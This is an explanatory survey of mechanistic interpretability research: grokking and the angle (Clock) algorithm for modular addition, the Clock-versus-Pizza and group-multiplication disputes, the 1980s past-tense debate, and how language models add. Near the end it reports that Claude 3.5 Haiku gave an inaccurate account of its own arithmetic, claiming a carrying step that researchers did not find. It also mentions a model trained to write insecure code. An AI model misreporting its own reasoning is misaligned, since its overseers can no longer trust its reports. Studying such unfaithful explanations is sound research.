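Before grokking, the network's answers match modular addition on the 3,800 or so training sums but not on the rest. Afterwards, they match on nearly all the others too. Its accuracy on the training sums is the same before and after, so looking at those sums alone would not reveal the change.

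### Adding numbers as angles

Nanda and colleagues worked out what the finished network does. It treats each number as an angle, and it adds the angles.

A whole number k, called the frequency, fixes how far apart the numbers lie on the circle. The angle for the number a is wa, where w = 2πk/p. The embedding supplies cos(wa) and sin(wa), the coordinates of a point on a circle. The attention layer and the hidden units then combine the points for a and b, using two identities from school trigonometry:

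cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The output layer compares the result with every candidate answer c:

cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc)

This cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network computes the cosine at several frequencies and adds up the results to get the score for c.

For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, each step round the circle is 360°/7, or about 51.4°. The number 5 has the coordinates (−0.22, −0.97) and 4 has (−0.90, −0.43). The first identity gives (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43), which is −0.22, and the second gives 0.97. The point (−0.22, 0.97) lies at about 103°, two steps round the circle, so the answer is 2. Here are the scores for all seven candidates at each of the three possible frequencies:

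| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency is enough to pick out 2, but two wrong answers come fairly close, with scores of 0.62. With p = 113, two wrong answers score 0.998 at every frequency. These two answers differ from one frequency to another, so adding the scores from several frequencies puts the right answer well ahead.

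Going round the circle takes care of the remainder, so no step here produces the number 9 or subtracts 7 from it. The rule "add, then subtract 7 if the total is too big" correctly describes the function, and most people would do the sum that way, but it is not the algorithm used here.

### The evidence for the angle algorithm

The first evidence came from the weights. Nanda and colleagues took the embeddings of all 113 numbers and applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The embeddings contained appreciable amounts of only six of the 56 possible frequencies. Later parts of the network used five of those six (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). The weights leading from the hidden units to the scores were also made of waves at these five frequencies, with a remainder of less than 0.55%.

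The activations also matched the account. The output layer reads ten quantities from the hidden units, two for each of five frequencies w. If the account is right, each pair should be cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)). These formulas explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variation in each quantity. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variation in the final scores.

A pattern in the weights or activations could still be a by-product that has no effect on the output, like the spare hidden unit added to network A earlier. So Nanda and colleagues also ran ablations, which remove part of a network's computation, and measured the change in the loss. The loss is lower when the network gives more probability to the right answers. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Removing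 the ten directions that the output layer reads from the hidden units raised it to 5.27, which is worse than guessing at random (about 4.73).

This is strong evidence that the angle rule guides the network rather than merely fitting its behavior. Each frequency is also used in every sum, so it is a much better candidate for one of Davies's causal common factors than anything Budding could point to in a language model.

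The account was less complete for individual hidden units. Most of them, 433 of 512, closely followed a formula built from waves of a single frequency, and replacing those units with the formula raised the loss by only 3%. But the formula contains products such as cos(wa)cos(wb), and it was unclear how ReLU units could produce these, since they never multiply their inputs together.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, give a fuller explanation for a simpler network, which has 512 hidden units, p = 23 and no attention layer. Each unit's incoming weights trace out a wave, cos(wj + φ) for the number j, where φ is a shift, or phase, that differs between units. Its outgoing weights trace out a wave with the same frequency and twice the phase. The reason for the doubling is easiest to see if the unit squares its input, which is the case they use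 for most of their theory. Squaring cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ) produces, among other terms,

2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ) = cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a−b))

The first term on the right is a wave in a + b with phase 2φ, so outgoing weights with the same phase pick it out. The other terms are mostly noise. Units that share a frequency have phases spread evenly around the circle, so much of the noise cancels when the output layer adds their outputs. He and colleagues compare this to a majority vote.

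The cancellation is not perfect, and they call the result a "flawed" indicator of the right answer. Working through the squared case shows that smaller peaks remain at c = 2a and c = 2b. For 5 + 4 modulo 7, these are at 3 and 1, and the peak at the correct answer, 2, is still higher than both.

He and colleagues also explain where the frequencies come from. Each unit starts with a random mixture of them, and during training the one that started out strongest and with its phases best aligned comes to dominate. The frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 are therefore the result of chance in one training run.

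It is less clear why training produces waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (October 2026) points out that the analysis by He and colleagues starts by breaking the weights down into waves, and so assumes that waves are relevant to the task. A network's ability to add with waves doesn't explain why training must find them.

### What happens before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five frequencies, they looked for them in copies of the network saved earlier in training. They measured how well each copy did with only those frequencies, and how well it did on the training sums without them.

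For the first 1,400 passes through the data, the network memorised the training sums without using the five frequencies. Between 1,400 and 9,400 passes, it increasingly used the frequencies for the training sums, but its accuracy on unseen sums barely changed. Between 9,400 and 14,000, the memorised answers faded from the weights, and accuracy on unseen sums finally rose sharply. The rule therefore formed gradually, and accuracy jumped when the memorised answers stopped interfering with it.

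The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still gives much the same explanation. It describes grokking as a competition between a memorising circuit and a generalising one, where a circuit is a group of parts that do a job together. Weight decay favours whichever circuit gets the same result with smaller weights. This account has some support because it correctly predicted two effects that nobody had reported: "ungrokking", in which a network goes back to memorising when it continues training on too little data, and "semi-grokking", in which it generalises only partly.

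*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) places the start of the rule even earlier. It trained networks on modular addition with so many wrong answers in the data that they could not generalise, and their accuracy was 0.40%. The incoming weights still rose and fell in regular waves, and in most units the outgoing phase was the sum of the two incoming phases, as the angle algorithm requires. The researchers then built idealised networks from these phases, which got 95.8% of the sums right. The paper concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there.

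That conclusion depends on what "there" means. One could work the rule out from those weights, which is one of the earlier senses of "in the weights". But the rule did not guide the network's answers, since nearly all of them were wrong. The researchers also already knew what a solution looks like, and they built the idealised networks by combining phases from the weights with clean waves of their own. In this case, one can apparently recover most of a rule from a network that doesn't follow it.

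### The clock and the pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the angle algorithm the Clock and found that some networks use a different one. They compared two transformers with p = 59: a standard one and one with constant attention, which always combined the two embeddings in the same proportions. Both put the numbers on circles and got every sum right, but the one with constant attention had no easy way to multiply.

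The network averages the two points instead of adding their angles. The average lies inside the circle, where the toppings go on a pizza, and its direction determines the sum. For 5 + 4 modulo 7 at frequency 1, the midpoint of (−0.22, −0.97) and (−0.90, −0.43) is (−0.56, −0.70), which lies at about 231°, or four and a half steps round the circle. Doubling that gives nine steps, the same position as two.

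The sum 0 + 2 has the same answer, but its midpoint lies at one step, exactly opposite. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on a single line through the centre, some on one side of the centre and some on the other. The network's output therefore must not depend on which side a point is on, and taking an absolute value removes that dependence. ReLU units can easily compute absolute values because relu(x) + relu(−x) = |x|, as in network B for exclusive-or. The network can then double the angle by computing |cos t| − |sin t|, which is close to cos 2t.

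The disadvantage is that midpoints can fall close to the centre, where their direction is hard to read. The Pizza's score for c is the Clock's score times an extra factor:

|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The Pizza's score for a right answer depends on how far apart the two numbers are. At frequency 1, it gives the right answer a score of 0.90 for 5 + 4, 0.62 for 0 + 2 and 0.22 for 6 + 3, while the Clock gives 1 for all three. Networks compensate by running several Pizzas at different frequencies, so that a pair opposite each other on one circle is closer together on another.

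Zhong and colleagues told the two algorithms apart with three kinds of measurement:

| Measurement | Constant attention | Standard attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity between the effects of nudging a's embedding and b's | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance (near 0 if the right answer's score depends only on a − b) | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

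The first row is the weakest evidence for the Pizza. A network that always combines its embeddings in fixed proportions will respond to both embeddings in much the same way, whatever it does next. This symmetry rules out the Clock, which multiplies the embeddings, but doesn't show which method the network uses instead. The dependence on a − b is more specific to the Pizza. When Zhong and colleagues cut the constant-attention network down to a single circle, its accuracy fell to zero at particular differences between a and b, as the Pizza formula predicts. That formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores from each isolated circle, against about 75% for the Clock formula.

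Which algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture. Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and found that networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as it increased. Wider networks switched at a higher strength. Some networks seemed to run both algorithms, with some circles working as Clocks and others as Pizzas. Many of their one-layer networks may use neither, since only 34% passed a strict test for circular embeddings.

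The Clock and the Pizza give the same answer for all 59 × 59 = 3,481 inputs, much as Quine's two grammars agree on every case. But they differ in the scores behind those answers, which are also outputs. They also respond differently when someone moves an embedding to a point that stands for no number, just as networks A and B gave different outputs for (0.5, 0.5). Part of the evidence for two algorithms is therefore evidence that the networks compute different functions, even though their final answers match.

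### Are they one algorithm after all?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out a single, more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, suppose a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, so the number must be 10, the only one on both lists.

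Sets such as {3, 10, 17, ...} are called cosets. The theorem applies only when the modulus splits into smaller factors, as 91 splits into 7 × 13. A prime such as 59 or 113 doesn't split this way, so it has no useful cosets. McCracken and colleagues replace cosets with approximate cosets, sets of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency. In the table for 5 + 4, for example, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at frequency 1; 2, 5 and 6 at frequency 2; and 0, 2 and 4 at frequency 3. Each frequency narrows down the answer, and only 2 is in all three sets.

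On this view, whether a network multiplies the points or averages them is an implementation detail, like the choice between a queue and a linked list in a program that searches a graph. A follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), describes the idea geometrically. It treats a pair of numbers as a point on a torus (the surface of a doughnut) and the answer as a point on a circle, and hypothesizes that all these networks approximate the same map from the torus to the circle through different intermediate steps.

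McCracken and colleagues derive testable predictions from their description of the networks' shared method, "narrow down the candidates, then combine the clues". Without those predictions the description would be nearly empty, because an abstract enough description fits any two methods. Each new frequency rules out a share of the remaining wrong answers, so the number of frequencies needed by a network with trainable embeddings or several layers should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. When they trained networks with moduli of very different sizes, the counts closely followed a logarithmic curve in Clocks, Pizzas and plain networks without attention. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that produce exact cosets.

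Researchers also replaced hidden units with fitted waves. In plain networks with up to four layers, they could replace every unit without losing any accuracy. In transformers, simple waves were enough only for the first layer, and later layers needed more complicated terms. No one has yet explained why plain networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every possible frequency, while adding a layer or an embedding cuts the number to a handful.

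So the unification has real content, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were mistaken. They and McCracken and colleagues describe the networks at different levels of detail, and whether two networks share a rule depends on the level:

| What one compares | Two Clocks | A Clock and a Pizza |
|---|---|---|
| The answer to each sum | Same | Same |
| Narrowing down the answer with several frequencies | Same | Same |
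| How the network combines the two points | Same | Different |
| Which frequencies the network uses | Usually different | Usually different |

None of these rows has a special claim to be "the" algorithm, any more than either version of Euclid's method did. But each row is a matter of fact that an experiment can check, and which one matters depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to predict how many frequencies a larger network will learn needs the second row. Someone who wants to know which sums will go wrong first when part of the network fails needs the third, because a damaged Pizza gets sums wrong when the two numbers lie opposite each other and a damaged Clock doesn't. (Whether networks in general have one correct description is a later topic.)

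### A dispute over shuffles

Modular addition is an example of a mathematical group, a set of things that can be combined and undone according to a few simple laws. Another group, called S5, is the set of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Combining two rearrangements means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine rearrangements and proposed a general version of the angle algorithm. Mathematicians can represent each element of a group by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices matches combining the two elements. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, and each frequency gives a different set of them. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices for its two inputs, multiplies them and compares the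 product with the matrix for each possible answer. In their main network, two such sets of matrices explained 84.8% of the variation in the scores, and removing the rest reduced the loss by 70%. Other networks used other sets, so the researchers concluded that the general principle was universal but the particular circuits were not.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up and came to a different conclusion. They found that nearly every hidden unit sorted the rearrangements into cosets, and they saw no sign of matrix multiplication except in one simple case. A typical coset in S5 is the set of all rearrangements that put a particular object in a particular position. Each of the two inputs contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 to the unit, and the two contributions cancel exactly when the combined rearrangement belongs to the unit's coset.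 Knowing which of the 25 pairings of an object with a position hold is enough to identify the rearrangement.

Both groups accept the simple case. Every rearrangement is even or odd, depending on how many swaps it takes, and combining two rearrangements gives an odd one when exactly one of them is odd, which is exclusive-or again. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that the networks compute it with two hidden units, relu(s1 − s2) and relu(s2 − s1), where s is 1 for an even rearrangement and −1 for an odd one. Network B has the same hidden units.

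Stander and colleagues tested their account on 128 networks by making changes whose effects it predicted. If all that matters is whether a hidden unit's two inputs cancel, reversing the sign of both should preserve accuracy, and reversing only one should eliminate it. Accuracy was 100% with both reversed and 0% with one reversed. They also replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which should make the units better at detecting whether the inputs cancel. Accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell.

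Wu and colleagues ran the same interventions on a network that they knew could not use cosets in this way, and the results came out in the same direction. The original results are therefore only weak evidence for the coset account, although different results could have counted against it.

Wu and colleagues argue that both earlier groups described individual units correctly but missed how the units fit together. The matrices in these networks rearrange a small, fixed set of vectors (lists of numbers that can be pictured as arrows). In the most common case for S5, there are five vectors, evenly spaced in four dimensions, and the network needs 25 hidden units, one for each ordered pair of vectors, including each vector paired with itself. Chughtai and colleagues were puzzled that networks learn one of two S5 representations far more often than the other, even though their matrices are the same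 size. The vector count explains this, because the rarer representation needs at least ten vectors and therefore at least 100 units.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues turned each into a short proof of a network's minimum accuracy. A good account should allow a proof that guarantees high accuracy in less time than it takes to try every input. Across 100 networks, proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed more than 0%. Proofs based on the new account took about a third of the time needed to try every input and guaranteed 50.4% on average, with close to 100% for roughly half the networks and 0% for the other half.

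Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts for single units by proving that a unit's response to one input fits their new description exactly when it fits both of the old ones. They claim less for whole networks, and say they understand about half of the ones they trained. In many of the others, some of the pairings were missing or the units did not line up as the account requires, even though every one of those networks fitted both earlier descriptions. Later work sometimes treats the question as settled anyway. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) reports that Wu and colleagues unified the two accounts, and *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) extends the theory of how such representations arise to arbitrary finite groups.

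## Do networks learn one general rule or many special cases?

Modular addition has one rule and no exceptions, but the English past tense has many. Most verbs add -ed, about 180 are irregular, and some of the irregular verbs fall into small families such as sing/sang and ring/rang. In the 1980s the past tense became the main test of whether a network could do without rules, and much the same argument later resumed over how language models add.

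### A network that learned the past tense

Children usually learn the English past tense in three stages. At first they use a few common past tenses, such as "came" and "went", and get most of them right. Later they start saying "comed" or "camed", and if someone teaches them an invented verb, "rick", they may say "ricked". Eventually they return to the correct irregular forms and keep adding -ed to other verbs. Many psychologists took the middle stage as evidence that the child had acquired a rule, since no adult says "comed" or "ricked".

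The psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland (1986), in *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, described a network that goes through similar stages. They argued against the view that speakers have explicit rules in their heads that they can't consciously access. They illustrated the alternative with a honeycomb, whose regular pattern comes from balls of wax pressing against each other. A rule can describe this pattern even though no rule is stored in the wax.

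The network has 460 input units for the sounds of a verb's stem, 460 output units for the sounds of its past tense, and no hidden layer. Each pair of input and output units has its own weight, for a total of 211,600 weights. Each unit stands for three sound features in a row, such as an unvoiced consonant, a vowel and a voiced consonant. "Came" contains that sequence, so it turns that unit on. An output unit adds up the weights from the active inputs, and the higher the total, the more likely it is to come on. The training procedure raises each of those weights by 1 if the output unit stays off when it should be on, and lowers each by 1 if it comes on when it should be off.

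Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular, and it learned them fairly well. After ten rounds they added 410 more verbs, most of them regular. For about the next 20 rounds, the network was more likely to produce forms like "gived" than "gave". It then gradually returned to the correct forms, and by the end it made almost no errors on the 420 verbs.

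Rumelhart and McClelland trained a toy network with eight inputs and eight outputs on a rule with one exception. Each input pattern turns on one unit from 1–3, one from 4–6 and one from 7–8. The rule is to keep the first two and swap 7 and 8, so that 2-5-7 becomes 2-5-8. Of the 18 possible patterns, 17 follow the rule and one, 1-4-7, stays the same. The network first learned the exception and one regular pattern, then trained on all 18. After ten rounds on the full set, it was applying the rule to the exception too, but after 500 it got nearly everything right.

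To see how one set of weights can handle both, consider output unit 7. It should come on for 1-4-7 but stay off for every other pattern that contains 7. Suppose its weights are −3 from input 7, +3 from input 8, +2 from inputs 1 and 4, and 0 from the rest. (Training produced more complicated weights that work in a similar way.) If the chance of coming on is 1/(1 + e^(−total)), the results are:

| Input pattern | Total for output unit 7 | Chance of coming on | Correct state |
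|---|---|---|---|
| 1-4-7 (exception) | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 73% | On |
| 1-5-7 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% | Off |
| 2-4-7 | 2 − 3 = −1 | 27% | Off |
| 2-5-7 | −3 | 5% | Off |

The −3 weight enforces the rule, and the two +2 weights together override it for the exception. But the +2 weights also make the unit less reliable on 1-5-7 and 2-4-7, which are regular but resemble the exception. The network doesn't store the exception separately, so no one could delete it without affecting similar patterns.

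Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the full network on 86 verbs it had not seen. It added the regular ending to most of them. It also correctly produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", but wrongly produced "slept" for "slip". They concluded that the rule does not have to be more than a description of the language. In Quine's terms, the -ed rule fits the network's behaviour but does not guide it.

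### Pinker and Prince's objections

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the linguist Alan Prince replied in 1988 with *On Language and Connectionism*, which started with the network's score. Of the 86 new verbs, 72 were regular, and Pinker and Prince counted 24 of those as failures. For six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no answer had enough support to count. For the other 18, at least one wrong form did, such as "membled" for "mailed" or "toureder" for "toured". This count is strict, because the correct form also had enough support for 12 of those 18 verbs. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that young children produced the regular form for invented verbs only 51% of the time in a well-known experiment. Pinker and Prince answered that such experiments underestimate children, and that children grow into adults who can always produce the past tense of "jump".

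Their more important objection was that the network cannot represent "any verb stem". The rule "add -ed to the stem" contains a variable, so it applies to a new verb whatever the verb sounds like. The network has only connections between particular sounds, so a new verb gets the right ending only if it sounds enough like verbs from training. In their view, the network failed on "jump" because it had learned many overlapping special cases and too few of them covered that verb.

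Other objections concern what the network can and can't learn. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same but have different past tenses, and a network whose only input is sound can't produce both. It could learn to pronounce words backwards, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to repeat them unchanged, though no human language has a rule that reverses words. Pinker and Prince also noticed that "kicked", "slugged" and "patted" end in different sounds, and that the same three endings turn up in the adjectives "hooked", "long-nosed" and "one-handed". A single rule of pronunciation explains all of these. If a network handles only past tenses, another network would have to learn the same pattern again for the adjectives.

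Some of this criticism applies only to the 1986 design. A language model gets the whole sentence, so it can distinguish "ring" from "wring". The objection about variables is harder to dismiss, because any network that learns from examples might have learned only what those examples have in common.

Pinker and Prince also distinguished three ways a network could relate to a theory of rules. It might carry out the rules, as a chip carries out a program. It might replace them, leaving the old rules as rough summaries of what the network does. Or it might contain symbols and operations that differ from the ones linguists had proposed. Rumelhart and McClelland presented their network as a replacement for rules, but Pinker and Prince thought it belonged mostly in the third category, because they could extract an unorthodox theory of language from its design and test it.

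Their own theory was a mixture, in which people generate regular forms by rule and memorise irregular ones. McClelland and Patterson, in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*, later set out the mixed theory's predictions. Children should acquire the regular ending suddenly, it should apply uniformly regardless of a verb's sound or meaning, and brain damage should be able to impair the rule separately from the memory. The single-network theory predicts the opposite in each case. These predictions made the dispute testable but didn't end it. Looking back after 25 years, Seidenberg and Plaut wrote that it was not clear who had won, though they thought the network's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

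### Rules as approximations

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, Smolensky (1988) took a position between the two camps. He compared symbolic rules to classical physics and networks to quantum physics. Classical physics predicts the path of a cricket ball extremely well, but it is an approximation to quantum physics, which also covers the cases where classical physics fails. He thought that rules similarly approximate the large-scale behaviour of a network, whose exact laws describe numbers passing between units.

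In the table for output unit 7, for example, the rule "swap 7 and 8" predicts the most likely answer for 17 of the 18 patterns. The weights also predict the exception, and that the network will make errors more often on 1-5-7 than on 2-5-7. The rule doesn't distinguish those two patterns, so someone who knew only the rule would have to treat the extra errors as noise.

Pinker and Prince had a good reply to the idea that rules are only approximate. They argued that a computer's program and its circuits are both exact descriptions of it, at different levels. Smolensky agreed that this is true of ordinary computers but denied that it is true of minds. Their disagreement was factual, and the answer can differ from network to network. The modular addition networks described earlier are more like the computer, since after training they give the rule's answer to nearly every sum.

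Smolensky says that a theory of networks has to work out where the symbolic approximation holds and explain why, so calling a rule an approximation does not dismiss it. Unless the theory does this, "the rule is approximately true" is compatible with almost any pattern of errors.

### A bag of heuristics

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of predicting text, and nobody selects their examples to teach a general rule. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and concluded that they had neither learned a general method nor memorised a lot of sums.

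They used prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and found which parts of the model mattered by replacing activations with ones from a different arithmetic problem. A few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position in the prompt. The feed-forward layers in the second half of the model then produce the answer there. About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those layers were enough to get most problems right.

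Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One is active when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond when, for example, the first number is even. In "226 − 68 =", each neuron that raises the score of 158 adds only a little, but together they make it the highest. Nikankin and colleagues call this a bag of heuristics, a collection of rough rules that work independently and in no particular order.

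They sorted 91% of the important neurons into types by the pattern each responded to, then switched off one type at a time. Accuracy on sums that matched the pattern fell by an average of 29 points, from 95%, and fell less on sums that didn't match. Switching off neurons of several types relevant to the same sum lowered accuracy much more. This supports the claim that the neurons help cause the answers.

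On average, the sums the model got wrong had more neurons with matching heuristics than the sums it got right, so a lack of applicable heuristics did not cause the mistakes. But those neurons gave the correct answer less total support, partly because some failed to respond to sums that fit their pattern.

Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge limits to these results. They chose the types of pattern themselves, so a neuron they labeled "a heuristic for results from 150 to 180" could also be part of something they weren't looking for. The models also treat a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Column addition needs separate digits, so a model that reads numbers digit by digit might well learn a different method.

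### Something more like a general method

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and found that the models place numbers on circles, much as the small networks in the modular addition experiments do. The models use four circles, which repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, and a straight line that increases with the number. A line and a circle together make a helix, the shape of a corkscrew.

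Adding the angles for 36 and 59 on each circle narrows down the answer:

| Circle repeats every | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Total (less full turns) | What it says about the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | It is odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | It is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | It ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | It is 95 or very close |

On the largest circle, 95 is only 3.6° from 94 and 96, so a small error there could change the answer. On the circle for last digits, 95 is 36° from each of them.

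To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced its activations for a number with values calculated from a nine-term formula for a helix. This restored most of the effect of the real activations, and more than a standard statistical summary with the same number of terms. They also found that attention heads move the two helices to the last position, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers read the answer from it.

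The evidence is weakest for the most important step, in which layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for a and b into one for a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses the trigonometric identities given earlier for modular addition, but they couldn't isolate that calculation. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B than in the other models, so Llama3.1-8B may use other methods too. GPT-J got only 80.5% of the sums right, so if it has a general method, it doesn't carry it out reliably.

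The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. A neuron that reads from the circle for last digits will be active for answers with certain endings, and one that reads from a larger circle will be active for a range of answers. Nikankin and colleagues would classify both as heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that waves with the same four periods described the inputs to GPT-J's most important neurons well, and that replacing those inputs with the fitted waves kept roughly 75% of the performance. So at least some of the "bag of heuristics" could be a more systematic method examined one neuron at a time. Researchers still disagree about whether the systematic part accounts for most of the performance.

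### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic studied this sum in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, that the model works along parallel paths. One path estimates that the answer is in the low nineties. Another uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the answer ends in 5. Together these give 95.

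The path for last digits was also useful outside sums. It was active when the model had to predict the year a journal published a particular volume, which requires adding the volume number to a date. Pinker and Prince found this kind of sharing missing from the past-tense network, where knowledge about verb endings could not help with "long-nosed".

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, but the researchers found no carrying step in its computation of the answer.

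### Predicting orbits without gravity

Everyone knows the rules of arithmetic and can check a network against them. It is harder to tell whether a network that predicts the physical world well has learned the laws behind it. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). A foundation model is one trained on a large body of data for later use on many tasks. Their model learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately.

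Their test, the inductive bias probe, measures how a model extends a little new information. The researchers train the model on a small set of extra examples, see what it then predicts for other cases, and repeat this with many such sets. If a model has organised its knowledge around the quantities in Newton's theory, such as masses and distances, it should extend the new examples in ways that depend on those quantities.

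The model trained to predict orbits did not learn one general rule. When Vafa and colleagues trained it further to predict the forces on the planets and searched for a formula that matched its predictions, they found strange formulas that changed with the sample of solar systems. None was Newton's law, in which force is proportional to the product of the masses divided by the square of the distance. They concluded that the model had learned heuristics suited to predicting orbits, which did not carry over to related problems.

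This is good evidence that accurate predictions don't show that a network has the law a physicist would use. It is weaker evidence that the network has no general rule. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits with three compact laws decades before Newton explained them by a force, and a network could similarly learn general rules for orbits without learning the force law. The probe also depends on further training, which changes the weights, so a poor result might partly reflect how that training went.

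### When do heuristics add up to a rule?

If a rule only has to describe the network's function, all that matters is the share of cases the heuristics get right. Claude's two paths, one estimating the sum and the other finding its last digit, show how rough heuristics can together cover every case. If the estimate is always less than 5 away from the true sum, only one number that close to the estimate has the right last digit, so the two paths together compute addition exactly, though neither does alone. If the estimate is sometimes 6 off, some answers will be wrong by exactly 10, and "it adds" becomes an approximation in Smolensky's sense.

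A method can be general even if part of it is a look-up table. A child who does column addition has also memorised that 6 and 9 make 15. A table of last digits needs 100 entries, one for each pair of digits, whereas a table of all sums up to 99 + 99 needs 10,000. Each entry in the small table is used in 100 different sums, much as each word in Evans's invented language was used in ten sentences. Column addition is general because it applies the same table to one column after another, however many there are.

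Overlap between heuristics is harder to interpret. Several neurons support each answer in Llama3-8B, so removing one type of neuron leaves many sums correct. This makes the model robust, but it also means the model lacks the single mechanism for every sum that Davies's condition for following a rule requires. The helix would come closer to meeting that condition, since the model would use the same few circles for every sum. Researchers could test this by shifting an activation along one circle and checking whether the answer changes by the corresponding amount for every pair of numbers. If the model relied on a loose collection of heuristics, the answer would change by that amount for only some pairs.

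Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs is the most informative of these tests, because heuristics that cover every familiar case may fail on new ones. A neuron that supports answers from 150 to 180 doesn't help when the answer is 1,158. The 1986 network produced no answer for "jump", and the orbit model went wrong when it was asked about forces instead of positions. Even GPT-J's helix may cover only a limited range of numbers. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the model's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, which suggests that it treats three-digit numbers differently.

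Still, a failure on unfamiliar inputs may only be a slip in applying a rule, and the kind of error can help show which method produced it. Someone who forgets to carry in 36 + 59 gets 85, which is 10 too low. A system like Claude's could also get 85 if its estimate came out too small, but it could just as well get 105 if the estimate came out too large. Distinguishing the two methods would therefore take more than one wrong answer, though a few hundred might be enough.

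### Can a model report its own rule?

Researchers can't learn which steps a model took just by asking it. Claude's account of carrying the 1 correctly describes the function, since carrying gives 95, but not the steps Claude took. The model probably learned to explain addition from the many explanations written by people in its training data, and learned to add separately. Quine had the same worry about asking speakers which grammar they use, but researchers can look inside the model.

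Smolensky had anticipated this kind of separation. He distinguished between knowledge that a network applies directly, through weights that map input to output, and stated rules that it has stored and can retrieve and follow one at a time. Both are in the weights, and a network can have either without the other. Claude can presumably follow the stated rule for column addition if asked to write down each step, even though it uses a different method when it answers immediately.

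In other experiments, models seemed better able to describe their own behaviour. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues further trained language models on a narrow kind of behaviour and then asked them to describe themselves. One model learned to choose the riskier option in gambles, from examples that never described the choices as risky. When asked about its attitude to risk, it called itself bold. Another model, trained to write insecure code, said that it wrote insecure code. The extra training had not taught either model to describe itself this way.

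In *Looking Inward* (2024), researchers trained models to predict properties of their own behaviour in hypothetical situations. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on the same data about it, and when the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions changed too. This is evidence that a model can use information about itself beyond the examples it has been given.

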